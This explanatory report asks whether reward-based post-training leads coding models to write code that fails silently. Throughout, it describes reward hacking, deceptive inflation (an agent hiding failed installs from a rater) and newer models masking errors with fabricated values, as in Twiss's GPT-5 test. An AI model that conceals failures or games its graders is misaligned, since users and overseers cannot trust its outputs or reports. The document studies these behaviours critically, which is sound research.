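# Does training for apparent helpfulness make language models write code that fails silently?

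## Silent failure in code and how coding models are trained

A program fails silently when it does not do its task but keeps running and gives no sign of the fault to the user or the code that called it. Programmers report that large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, including code) often write code that fails this way. One proposed cause is the later part of a model's training, in which developers reward outputs that people, other models or automatic tests rate as good.

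This short function, in the programming language Python, has the defect:

```python
def get_price(item):
    try:
        return database.lookup(item)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

The function looks up an item's price in a database and returns 0 if anything goes wrong. Suppose a shop sells a lamp at $40, a chair at $60 and a desk at $200, and another part of the program calls `get_price` for each to work out the average price. The right answer is (40 + 60 + 200) / 3 = $100. If the database connection drops just before the desk lookup, the program averages 40, 60 and 0 and reports $33.33. No error message appears, and the figure looks like a normal price, so whoever reads it has no reason to doubt it. Any code that uses it to set discounts will set them wrongly. Even someone who checked each of the three values might think the 0 meant the item was free.

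The repair is to delete the handler:

```python
def get_price(item):
    return database.lookup(item)
```

The same dropped connection now stops the program at the desk, with an error message that identifies the failing line. The shop gets no average, which is inconvenient, but it doesn't get a false one. Programmers call this failing fast, which means stopping with a clear error as soon as something is wrong.

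### Exceptions, and when to catch them

An exception is a signal that a program raises when it cannot complete an operation. In Python, a programmer who expects that some lines might fail puts them in a `try` block, followed by an `except` clause, or handler, that names the kind of exception it deals with. According to *Errors and Exceptions* in the Python documentation, if the exception matches that kind, Python skips the rest of the `try` block, runs the handler and continues with the code after it. Otherwise, Python passes the exception outward through the calling code until it finds a matching handler. If there is none, the program stops and prints an error message. Python therefore stops by default when an exception is raised, and a programmer or model has to write extra code to make the failure silent.

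Swallowing an exception means catching it and continuing without fixing the fault or passing the error on. `get_price` does this with a broad handler, which catches every kind of exception. The handler was meant for bad connections, but it would also hide a spelling mistake. If the programmer had typed `databse` for `database`, Python would raise an exception about an unknown name, the handler would catch it, and every item in the shop would cost 0. The Python documentation advises programmers to name the exceptions they intend to handle and let unexpected ones through. It describes the usual pattern for `except Exception` as printing or logging the error and then raising it again, so that the caller can handle it too.

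The 0 is a fallback value: a substitute that a function returns when it could not obtain the real result. Other common ones are an empty list and invented sample data. Some fallbacks hide more than others. Had `get_price` returned Python's `None`, which stands for "no value", the addition would have failed a moment later, some distance from the real fault but at least visibly. Shore (2004), in *Fail Fast*, called this sort of behaviour "failing slowly" and illustrated it with a setting for the maximum number of connections to a web system. In one version of his code a missing setting produces a default of 10. A developer misspells the setting's name in a configuration file, everything seems fine, and customers later run into slowdowns that could take days to explain. In the other version the program stops at once and names the missing setting and the file, and the developer fixes it in 30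 seconds. (The durations are Shore's illustration, not measurements.)

Defensive coding means adding checks, handlers and fallbacks against possible faults. It doesn't in itself hide failures, and in several situations a good programmer will catch an exception and keep going.

One is a retry. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the training of Mellum 2, a coding model from the software company JetBrains. The training system sends each of the model's answers to a separate service for scoring. If the service cannot score the answer, the answer gets zero. If the service is briefly unavailable, the system tries again. Had it recorded a zero in both cases, a broken server would have looked exactly like a bad answer, which is the same defect as in the price function. But retries can also hide failures. *Fail Fast, Fail Often*, by the Cooperative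 Computing Lab at the University of Notre Dame, criticises a file-copying function that keeps retrying for about an hour before it gives up. It argues that in software built in layers, each layer should define clearly how it fails and then be free to fail. A retry with a small limit, followed by an error if it still fails, allows for brief outages without hiding longer ones.

A documented default is also legitimate. If a function is documented to return an empty string when a customer left no delivery note, the caller knows what an empty string means. But if the function also returns an empty string when the database is down, it fails silently, because the caller can't distinguish that failure from a missing note.

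Shore recommends a catch-all handler at the outer edge of a program that works through a batch of commands. It catches any exception that a command raises, logs it, pages the system administrator and moves on to the next command. This handler is as broad as the one in `get_price`, but it alerts a person to the failure. Shore adds that programmers should avoid catch-all handlers everywhere else in the program, because those keep exceptions from reaching the one at the edge.

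An acceptable handler differs from a silent failure, then, in letting those who rely on the result find out that the operation failed. A log entry doesn't always do this. In *AIRA*, a framework for inspecting AI-generated code, Parris (2026) gives the example of a function that tries to save some data, logs a warning if saving fails, and returns the status "ok" anyway. An administrator might see the warning, but the code that called the function will proceed as though the data had been saved. Counting broad handlers is therefore a rather crude way to count silent failures, since the count includes both Shore's batch handler and `get_price`. Parris grants that some such behaviour is intentional.

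### How developers train a coding model

Developers train a model in stages, the later of which are called post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when the model is used, rather than from larger models alone.

The first stage of training is text prediction. The model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and training adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model. For Mellum 2, Kojic and colleagues used about 10.6 trillion tokens and raised the share of code from 23% in the first phase to 59% in the last. Some of the code came from source files in public repositories. A base model continues a file the way such files usually continue, including the error handling,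 which in human-written code sometimes swallows exceptions.

Next, developers train the model on supervised examples, which are requests paired with good responses that the model learns to predict. For a coding model, many of these are recordings of agents, which are models that run commands and edit files over many steps. Some examples deal directly with errors, such as the recoveries from failed tool calls in Mellum 2's training data. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the model of that name, describes keeping the mistaken steps in a recording but excluding them from the training signal, so that the model learns to correct mistakes without being trained to make them.

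After this, most developers use reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, an automated process called a grader gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The source of that reward matters most for this report's question. An instruction-tuned model is one that has learned to follow requests from examples, and usually through reinforcement learning as well.

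**Approval-based reward** depends on how good an answer seems to a rater, meaning a person or an AI model that judges outputs by looking at them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Nobody could do this for every answer that the model produces in training, so developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer *A* a score *r(A)*. The standard formula connects scores to choices:

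$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives program *A* a score of 2.0 and program *B* a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that a rater would choose *A* about 82 times in 100. If the scores were equal, it would predict 50 times in 100. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them.

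To fit the scores, developers penalise the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose *A*, the penalty here is about 0.20. If the rater chose *B*, it is about 1.70, and training raises *r(B)* and lowers *r(A)*. The scores therefore come to reflect whatever regularly sways raters, whether or not it makes a program better. A reward model of this kind ordinarily receives only the request and the answer, not the result of running `get_price` with the database disconnected.

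Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the same procedure with an AI model making the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation, a newer variant, trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the conventional reward model, for tasks that are hard to verify, with a judge that writes an evaluation guided by a rubric. The model being trained also serves as the judge. The score still depends on how an answer looks to a rater, so this remains approval-based reward.

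**Test-based reward** depends on running the code against automatic tests. Researchers often call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For Mellum 2, Kojic and colleagues wrote coding tasks in twelve languages, each with its own tests, and set the reward to the fraction of tests that pass: a program that passes 8 tests out of 10 earns 0.8. They chose RLVR over RLHF on the ground that a program could check every task in their collection for correctness, which spared them a reward model and its errors. (They did also run a language model as a judge for free-form answers, so their grading wasn't free of opinion.)

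An attempt's score matters only relative to the scores of other attempts at the same task. In Mellum 2's version of the method, each attempt's advantage is its own reward minus the average of the others. If four attempts get rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, the best has an advantage of 1.0 − 0.6 = +0.4 and becomes more probable, while the worst has 0.2 − 0.87 = −0.67 and becomes less probable. If every attempt gets the same reward, the trainer discards the group because there is nothing to learn from it. What the training can teach therefore depends on which situations the tests cover. When the tests all run against a working database, both versions of `get_price` pass them, and the reward doesn't favor either one.

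Both kinds of reward only approximate what developers want, so a model can learn to score well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. This is called reward hacking. Under test-based reward, for example, a model can write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs without solving the problem. Under approval-based reward, *GLM-5* describes the fault as a model exploiting "superficial patterns" instead of improving its core ability, and considers conventional reward models more vulnerable to it than judges that write out their evaluations.

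The term "reward hacking" implies a cause. A model that swallows exceptions is reward hacking if it does so because training gave higher scores to programs that swallowed them, but not if it picked up the habit from the many files in which people did the same, even if the code is identical. What Parris calls the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis is the claim that training scores cause the behavior.

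### Why the finished model does not show which stage is responsible

Current models go through several of these stages, in no fixed order. *GLM-5* puts the approval-based stage after reinforcement learning on reasoning and agent tasks. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) likewise leaves chat and style to the last of four reinforcement-learning stages. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes combining verifiable rewards where an objective check exists with a learned reward model where none does. Other developers drop approval-based training altogether, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, describes as common for reasoning and agent work. So not every coding model has been through RLHF, and in those that have, later training may also have shaped how they write code.

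The training stages also overlap and affect one another. Kojic and colleagues mixed supervised examples into the text-prediction stage, so even a base model may have seen some polished answers. GLM-5's developers improved their supervised examples using reinforcement learning, which means a reward can affect a model through examples alone. In experiments for *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, approval-based training on unfiltered general chat requests noticeably damaged other abilities, most visibly coding.

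Models also pick up habits from other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic data from other models among the training material. If one of those models swallowed exceptions, for whatever reason, a model trained on its output could copy the habit. The source of such a habit can be hard to trace. In a harmless example from Kojic and colleagues, early versions of Mellum 2 consistently introduced themselves as a Google assistant, although the team had used no Google model to generate data.

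Outsiders know even less about how the best-known commercial models are trained. Anthropic says it used RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, among other techniques, on Claude Opus 4.6. In describing post-training for the later Opus 5, it names no individual stages, though its *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data for reinforcement learning. In its account of GPT-5.5, OpenAI says that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, a description that does not specify the rewards.

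The first version of `get_price` would look the same whether the model that wrote it learned the handler from human code, supervised examples, raters' preferences, tests that never broke the connection, or another model's output. Comparing versions of one model from before and after a training stage gives better evidence. Kojic and colleagues released Mellum 2's base model and supervised versions along with the final ones, so anyone could give them all the same programming tasks and see after which stage swallowed exceptions become more frequent. With closed models, usually only the developer can do this.

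## The argument from reward to hidden errors

Parris proposed the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis in April 2026 to explain a problem he kept encountering while building software with AI coding tools. The tools put silent exception handlers into code that was supposed to keep audit records, in hundreds of generated functions by his account. He thinks training on human feedback is part of the cause. In his view, people give very low ratings to a program that crashes and are much more lenient with one that returns a result, even a wrong one. Over many rounds of training, that difference would push a model towards code that seems correct under the conditions in which people usually judge it.

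The hypothesis is more about the kind of failure than the number. A careless model would write more bugs of every sort, both loud and silent, but Parris expects a higher proportion of silent ones. He says such code lacks "failure truthfulness", which a system has if its "observable outputs accurately represent its internal success or failure state". The repaired version of `get_price` has this property. The first version lacks it, even though it could pass an ordinary test of correctness.

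Parris expects the same pressure to produce several habits:

- catching exceptions silently
- wrapping code in broad handlers
- falling back to a worse method without disclosing it
- returning an optimistic value where `None` or an exception would be accurate
- writing tests only for the cases in which everything works

He claims only that training is a plausible contributor. After measuring code in public repositories, he dropped the strongest version of the hypothesis, under which AI-written code would do worse on every check. He lists a controlled comparison of base models with RLHF models as future work.

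### What Casper and colleagues say

Parris writes that AI safety researchers have found that RLHF inherently trains models towards "fail-open" behaviour. (A system fails open if it carries on permissively after a fault, like an electric lock that releases in a power cut.) He cites *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of RLHF's weaknesses by Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023). The survey contains neither the term "fail-open" nor the claim that RLHF makes models write code that hides errors.

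The survey does support the general mechanism. Casper and colleagues point out that developers fit reward models to human approval, not human benefit, so a model can earn reward by exploiting the difference between the two. They expect RLHF to encourage misleading behaviour wherever a model can trick people into approving, and they warn that its failures will tend to be "ones that humans struggle to notice". In one of their examples, a simulated robot hand learned to move in front of an object instead of reaching for it, because the raters saw only flat images and couldn't tell the difference.

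Parris adds that earlier authors discussed the fail-open tendency mostly as "conversational evasion", and cites the same survey. The survey's closest passage is a remark that annotators who choose text to satisfy certain constraints can end up preferring evasive or unsubstantive answers. I don't see how this supports his claim.

An evasive answer doesn't do the task, but the user can usually see that, so it is more like an error message than a false price of 0. If raters reward evasion, that might even make silent failure less likely. The inference from misleading behaviour in general to exception handlers is therefore Parris's own and needs separate support.

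Casper and colleagues are also cautious about sycophancy, a related behaviour in which a model panders to its user's opinions. They note that base models do this too, that RLHF can amplify it in some cases, and that it remains unclear how much of it RLHF causes.

### The four premises

The argument needs four things to be true:

1. Raters see only a sample of what a program can do.
2. Within that sample, a crash costs more than a wrong but plausible result.
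3. Training turns this difference in score into a difference in what the model writes.
4. The habit carries over to new code.

The claim about sampling is the safest, because nobody tests a program under every possible fault, and raters miss errors even when the evidence is in front of them. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time, and another in which people overlooked security holes that AI assistants had introduced into code.

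The claim about crashes is much less certain. Parris gives no measurements of how raters score crashes and wrong results. The claim is plausible for a rater who runs the script and sees either a screen of error text or a number. But an experienced programmer who reads the script might well mark the handler down. Raters may also be kinder to a crash with a clear message, such as "cannot reach the price database", than to one with an obscure message.

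Reinforcement learning works by amplifying differences in score, so the only question there is by how much. It is harder to say whether the habit carries over to new code, because training rewards particular programs written for particular requests. From those programs, a model could learn to catch exceptions around an unreliable web service, which is often sensible, or to catch them everywhere. Casper and colleagues describe how a model can learn the wrong lesson even from entirely correct rewards, if the right behaviour is correlated with something else during training. For example, raters might be right to reward a retry with a small limit, and that reward might still encourage exception handlers that they shouldn't reward. Training would then have caused silent failures without fooling any rater, which isn't quite what Parris has in mind.

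### Preventing a crash and looking careful

An error handler can earn the model reward through crash avoidance, which means preventing a crash while a rater is judging the program. This can happen only if the rater runs the code and something goes wrong during the run.

A handler can also earn reward because it looks careful. A reader sees `try` and `except`, perhaps with a comment about robustness, and takes them as signs of thorough work. This can happen even if no one runs the code and there is no fault to catch. Parris mostly describes crash avoidance, but his phrase about the appearance of correctness covers both ways of earning reward.

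A reward model can come to favor error handlers even when raters are judging whether programs finish. Suppose raters run the programs and sincerely prefer those that finish. The reward model gets no record of those runs, so it has to predict the raters' choices from the text alone. If programs with handlers finished more often, it may learn to give a higher score to any program with a handler, including one that could never have crashed. Casper and colleagues describe the same effect with tone, where a reward model learns to reward confidence if confident answers are more often correct.

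### When hiding an error pays

Take some invented scores for the shop's pricing program on a day when the database fails. A program that stops with an honest error scores 0.3. A program that silently substitutes 0 scores 0.8 if the rater doesn't notice and 0.1 if the rater does. If raters notice with probability *d*, the silent program's expected score is

$$0.8(1-d) + 0.1d = 0.8 - 0.7d$$

This exceeds 0.3 when *d* is below 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. So raters could catch the trick two times in three and still reward it on average.

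The result depends heavily on how raters treat honesty. If they gave an honest error 0.6, hiding the error would earn a higher expected reward only when *d* was below about 0.29. If they instead gave 0.3 to a hidden error they noticed, the same as to an honest one, hiding would earn more at any *d* below 1.

The outcome also depends on how developers collect the judgments. Suppose the rater compares the two programs, as is usual in RLHF, and always picks whichever seems better. The silent program then wins whenever the rater misses the trick, so a reward model fitted to these choices will score it higher only if *d*, the chance that the rater catches the trick, is below 0.5. At *d* = 0.6, the silent program has the higher average score (0.38 against 0.3) but loses 60 comparisons in 100. Casper and colleagues illustrate the general point with one option that is always worth 1 and another that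 raters value at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest. The second option averages 4 but loses most comparisons.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) had already presented a formal version of this argument when Parris wrote. It analyses an agent that has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on graphics chips. The rater sees only a log. The agent can add `2>/dev/null` to its command, which discards error messages, so a failed installation doesn't show in the log.

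In their model the drivers are worth 1 point and a successful CUDA installation is worth 10. An openly failed installation costs 5, and a hidden failure costs 5 + *r*, where *r* is how much the rater dislikes concealment. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried (a total of 1) or tried, failed and hid it (a total of −4 − *r*). If the rater suspects concealment with probability *p*, the log is worth 1 − *p*(5 + *r*) to them. An open failure is worth −4. Hiding therefore wins when

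$$p < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With *r* = 2, the threshold is 5/7, or about 0.71, the same as in the shop. If the rater doesn't mind concealment in itself (*r* = 0), hiding earns more reward unless the rater is certain that it happened.

Suspecting hidden errors, unlike detecting them, also penalises honest agents. An agent that honestly stops after installing the drivers leaves the same log as one that hid a failure, so a suspicious rater marks both down. Lang and colleagues show that when CUDA is unlikely to install and suspicion is high, training favours an agent that attempts the installation anyway, with full logging, because stopping would look like a hidden failure. They call this overjustification, which means performing worse to avoid being underrated. They call hiding the error deceptive inflation, which means scoring higher by making the rater overestimate the result. They prove that if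 what happened fully determines what the rater sees, an agent that is optimal for the learned reward but not for the true one must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly optimal agent that scores lower under the learned reward. The result extends to direct preference optimisation.

In these terms, a handler that prevents a crash during judging is deceptive inflation. A handler that looks careful is also deceptive inflation if it makes readers overrate the program, but it is overjustification if readers underrate plain, correct code and the model adds a harmful handler to get a better rating.

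Lang and colleagues checked their thresholds by training small simulated agents on a synthetic rater. The agent that could hide errors switched behaviour exactly where the algebra predicted, but the test involved no language model or human raters. The researchers concede that real people don't calculate expected values over everything that might have happened, though they expect the problem to be at least as bad with real raters. They also note that a perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves would give correct feedback on average, so hiding errors should bring less reward as raters become familiar with the agent's behaviour.

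### How far training could amplify the habit

Developers often add a penalty to the reward for moving away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the trained model gives answer *y*, π_ref(*y*) is the starting model's probability, and *r*(*y*) is the reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models are, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible solution is

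$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a short proof. The quantity to maximise can be rewritten as β log *Z* − β KL(π‖π\*). Its first part doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π is π\*, so nothing else does as well. *EXACT* (2026) credits the formula for RLHF to Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, but *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same form back to control theory in the 2000s and to statistical physics.

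Suppose the starting model swallows exceptions in 10% of its programs, those programs get 1 point more reward than the others, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies their weight by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39. Their weight is then 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.739, compared with 0.9 for all other programs, so their share rises from 10% to 0.739/1.639, or about 45%.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this kind of training as preserving the starting model while tilting it by the reward. The result therefore depends heavily on how common a habit was before training. With the same advantage and β, a 1% habit would rise to about 7% and a 40% habit to about 83%, while a habit with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero. Human-written code and the reward could both be causes, since the model could pick up the habit from the code and the reward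 could then make it more frequent.

The shop's scores give a smaller advantage. If raters notice 30% of the time, the silent program averages 0.59, which is 0.29 more than the honest one. A habit that starts at 10% then rises to about 17% with β = 0.5 and to about 67% with β = 0.1. If raters notice 90% of the time, the advantage becomes −0.13, and the same 10% habit falls to about 3% with β = 0.1.

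Real training may not reach this optimum. It runs for a limited time on a limited number of attempts, and Casper and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as unstable and sensitive to its settings. The formula doesn't apply when developers use no penalty. It also treats each request separately, so we need experiments to test the premise that a habit learned on one request will appear on another.

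### When there is nothing to learn

Tests that run only against a working database can't distinguish the two versions of `get_price`, and neither can raters if the database never fails during judging and nobody reads the handler. In the model of Lang and colleagues, the advantage of hiding errors is proportional to the probability that the installation fails, so it is zero if the installation always works.

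The incentive to hide errors is weak if faults are rare during evaluation. Suppose the database fails in one evaluation out of 50 and raters notice the silent 0 in 30% of those cases. The average advantage falls from 0.29 to about 0.006, and even with β = 0.1, a model that hides errors 10% of the time before training would do so only about 10.5% of the time afterward. Crash avoidance can't explain a large increase unless faults are fairly common during evaluation.

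Training might reward broad handlers even when nothing outside the program fails, because they also hide the model's own mistakes, such as the misspelt `databse`. This effect should shrink as models make fewer mistakes. Handlers might also spread without making programs more correct. If a model's more thorough programs tend to be correct and also tend to contain handlers, training that rewards correct programs will make handlers more common too.

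### Approval and tests are different claims

Parris writes about human raters, but one of his examples is a script that earns credit for running to completion in a simple sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). An automatic test could award that credit. Claims about approval-based and test-based reward need separate evidence because a crash affects the two rewards differently.

Under an all-or-nothing test, a crash may score no lower than a wrong answer. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) points out that such a reward gives zero to both wrong output and syntax errors. A silent fallback therefore gains nothing unless the test happens to accept the fallback value, for instance because it expects 0 for an unknown item. *SecureCodeRL* proposes partial credit, with runtime stability scored separately from correct output. This helps a model learn from near misses, but a program that swallows its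 exceptions could also collect the credit for stability. That could restore the difference in reward between crashing and failing silently, which Parris's argument needs.

Tests can also discourage swallowed exceptions. The first version of `get_price` would fail a test that disconnects the database and requires an exception, and the repaired version would pass it. So a finding that test-based training increases swallowed exceptions would be evidence about the tests used, but little evidence about what raters like.

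Neither claim requires the model to reason about its grader. In the simplest case, programs with error handlers scored well, so training made them more likely, as it might with a style of comment. Even deceptive inflation, as Lang and colleagues define it, depends only on scores and the rater's errors, not on intent. A model might also reason about how its grader works and add a handler to score better. That strategy should vary with what the model thinks the grader rewards, whereas a reinforced habit should appear whether or not anyone is grading.

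### What each version predicts

If reward is the cause, a model should swallow exceptions more often after the reward stage than before it, on the same tasks. Silent failures should also make up a larger share of all failures, since a general drop in quality would produce more crashes as well. If neither happens, the hypothesis is wrong for that model and that stage, even if the finished model often swallows exceptions.

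The versions differ on where the increase should appear and what should stop it:

| Proposed cause | Swallowed exceptions should increase | They should decrease or stay level |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, through crash avoidance | When raters run code that often fails and seldom check the result | When raters learn what really happened in each run; no change if nothing fails during judging |
| Approval, through looking careful | Even when nobody runs the code, and mostly as conspicuous handlers | When raters' instructions treat swallowing an exception as a defect |
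| Test-based reward | When tests give credit for finishing, or accept fallback values | When tests cause faults and require an exception; no direct pressure if no test triggers a fault |
| Reasoning about the grader | When the model has reason to think that its grader values clean runs | When the model believes that its grader penalises hidden errors, or that nobody is grading |

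## Programmers' reports and small tests of finished models

On 9 October 2025 Andrej Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, complained on X that language models are "mortally terrified of exceptions", however unlikely the exception. He said he didn't know what the laboratories were doing in reinforcement learning, but he suspected it was the cause and jokingly invited readers to sign a petition for better rewards. The post got almost 7,000 likes.

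In a second post he showed a function for dividing one number by another, supposedly written by a coding agent. Several readers quoted the function's message "division succeeded without known trauma". One wondered whether the model was being sarcastic about such a trivial request, and another asked to see the prompt. Without the prompt, it is hard to tell how much of the function came from the model's habits and how much from the request.

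Karpathy complains about too much error handling, and a division function that reports every problem is tedious to read but doesn't mislead anyone. Some replies describe something closer to silent failure. One programmer had seen all the recent major models insert fake values so that a function could never fail, and had to tell them that errors are acceptable. But another was happy with Claude Sonnet 4.5 after a "bonanza of swallowed exceptions" in earlier versions, so the anecdotes conflict on whether the problem is getting worse. They also don't show how common it is, because people rarely post ordinary code.

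"Reinforcement learning" covers both approval-based and test-based reward, and Karpathy didn't say which he meant. Some programmers who make the same complaint blame tests. Suppose a test opens the shop's order page and checks only that the page loads. If `get_price` raises an exception, the page doesn't load and the test fails, but if it logs a warning and returns 0, the page loads with the wrong price and the test passes. A test that runs many functions at once may never check the fallback value. This makes the test-based version of the hypothesis more plausible, although the complaints include no evidence about the tests developers use in training.

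The same programmers also object to defaults that involve no exception handler. In Python, `prices["desk"]` raises an exception if the table has no entry for a desk, while `prices.get("desk", 0)` returns 0. Returning 0 is a good choice if a missing entry means zero. If every item should have a price, it hides the fault as well as a broad handler would, and a search for `except` won't find it.

### Errors hidden from people who don't read the code

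DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, kept a more systematic record. It built more than 15 applications with five coding tools (Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit), and all testing was done as of November 2025. The researchers used "vibe coding", which means describing the program you want to an AI tool without reading the code it writes. They documented every failure and sorted hundreds of them into nine patterns.

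One of these patterns is poor error handling. According to DAPLab, agents often write just enough of it for an application to run from end to end, but not enough to tell the user when something goes wrong. In the group's example, a journal application has a button that generates a summary of the day's entry. When the request fails, the code catches the error and logs it to the browser's developer console, which vibe coders typically don't open, while the screen keeps showing "Generating…".

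DAPLab lists a harder-to-notice failure under a different pattern, problems with external services. The agent had set up the summary feature with a placeholder instead of asking the user for a real access key to an AI service. The request failed, and the application displayed a ready-made text beginning "Today was a good day…". Users who see this summary may not suspect a fault, at least until it contradicts the day they had, whereas a screen stuck on "Generating…" will eventually make them suspicious.

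Other silent failures on the list involve no error handling. In one, a shop wants 10% off any order over $40, but the agent takes 10% off each item that costs over $40. A customer who buys one item at $30 and another at $50 should pay $72 but is charged $75. The program raises no exception. The agent misunderstood the rule, as a human programmer might.

DAPLab contrasts the visible bugs of traditional software with the silent bugs of vibe coding, but this overstates the difference, since Shore described silent failures in ordinary software in 2004. DAPLab also gives no rates and no comparison with applications written by people. Its list of examples therefore can't test Parris's hypothesis, which predicts that silent failures will make up a larger share of all failures. The examples do show that agents from several vendors were writing code that failed silently in realistic projects in late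 2025, and that the users were in much the same position as a rater who sees only whether the program appears to work.

### A request with no correct fix

Jamie Twiss compared older language models with newer ones. He heads Carrington Labs, which supplies credit-risk models to lenders, and his team automatically runs AI-generated code to look for useful features in data. He published his test in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2026, and *Les assistants de codage IA sont-ils en train de rendre le code*, a report on a French site for programmers, reproduces much of it.

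Twiss wrote this Python code:

```python
df = pd.read_csv('data.csv')
df['new_column'] = df['index_value'] + 1
```

The first line loads a table from a file. The second adds 1 to each entry in the `index_value` column and stores the results in a new column. The table has no `index_value` column, so Python stops with an error message that names the missing column.

Twiss sent the error message to nine versions of ChatGPT, mostly variants of GPT-4 along with the newer GPT-5. He asked each one to fix the error and to return only the completed code, without commentary. No change to the code can supply missing data, so he considered the best answer to be a refusal or, failing that, code that would help to find the problem. He ran ten trials per model, or 90 in all, and put the answers into three classes:

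- helpful, if the answer suggested that the column was probably missing
- unhelpful, if it did something like restating his question
- counterproductive, if it did something like inventing data to avoid the error

Twiss counted all ten of GPT-4's answers as helpful. In three, GPT-4 ignored the instruction to return only code and explained that the column was probably missing. In six, it added code that, if the column was missing, either raised an error or filled the new column with an error message. In the remaining one, it returned his original code. That answer looks unhelpful by his own definitions, but it does little harm because the program would still stop with the same clear error.

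GPT-5 made the error go away every time, with this change to the second line:

```python
df['new_column'] = df.index + 1
```

`df.index` is the set of row labels in Python's table library, normally 0, 1, 2 and so on. Suppose the missing column should have held a price index with the values 104, 107 and 99. The new column should then contain 105, 108 and 100, but GPT-5's version fills it with 1, 2 and 3. Twiss thought this the worst possible result because the code runs and seems at first to work.

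He then repeated the test on Anthropic's Claude models and reported a similar pattern, but gave no counts. The older models mostly offered no solution, while the newer ones sometimes solved the problem and sometimes ignored it.

GPT-5's answer contained no exception handler, while six of GPT-4's helpful answers contained extra code to handle the error. Measuring silent failure by counting error-handling code could therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order. GPT-5's answer also fits an attempt to avoid a crash much better than an attempt to appear careful, because nothing in `df.index + 1` would look thorough to a reader.

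### How much the missing column can tell us

Twiss's ten trials per model are good evidence that GPT-4 and GPT-5 respond differently to this request. If the two models were equally prone to counterproductive answers, the chance that all ten such answers in 20 trials came from GPT-5 would be 1 in 184,756. But Twiss repeated one prompt, so his result is much weaker evidence about programming in general.

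A commenter in the forum thread *Newer AI Coding Assistants Are Failing in Insidious Ways* (brianpeiris, 2026) objected that the prompt's `index_value` is a plausible slip for the table's index. That seems right. Row labels usually start at 0, and programmers often add 1 to get row numbers that start at 1. GPT-5 may have been guessing what Twiss meant, and the guess would have been correct for many users. It would still be an unannounced guess, but guessing a user's intention is a different fault from inventing data to suppress an error. Twiss could have distinguished the two faults by using a column name with no obvious substitute, such as `customer_income`.

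The same commenter objected that forbidding explanation invites a bad fix. Three of GPT-4's answers counted as helpful because they broke the instruction, so a model that follows instructions more exactly would score worse for that reason alone. But a model could follow the instruction and still be honest. In six other trials, GPT-4 obeyed it and made the fault visible through the code, as GPT-5 could have done.

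Twiss's explanation is that developers train models on whether users accept the code. A user who runs GPT-5's version sees the error disappear and probably accepts it. A user who runs one of GPT-4's versions may get another error and reject an honest answer. In this report's terms, this is approval-based reward in which the users are the raters and are unlikely to notice the problem.

The test gives this explanation little support over its rivals, because every stage of training changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI had also used RLHF on GPT-4, so if training for human approval is the cause, the amount or kind of that training must have changed. The French report includes another explanation alongside Twiss's, which is that models learn from mediocre public code and increasingly from code that other models wrote. That could also make a newer model worse than an older one.

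### ChatGPT in 2023 mostly left exceptions unhandled

An earlier study fits Twiss's impression that older models hid fewer errors. In *From Misuse to Mastery*, Ren, Ye and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write code for 92 Java programming tasks from a tutorial website, all of which involved possible exceptions. Two of the researchers, each with more than five years of Java experience, reviewed the results. In 81 tasks (88%) they found incomplete exception handling, meaning that the code left at least one possible exception unhandled. In four they found incorrect handling, such as catching the wrong type of exception. In five they found what they call abuse of try-catch, the use of exception handlers excessively or where another construct would be better. The other two programs followed good practice.

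In one task, the program reads and replaces the list entry at a given position. ChatGPT's code didn't check that the position existed, so a bad position stops the program with an exception. Ren and colleagues count this as a defect, and it may be one in a finished product, but the failure is not silent. They might well also count the repaired version of `get_price` as defective, because it lets a database error reach the caller.

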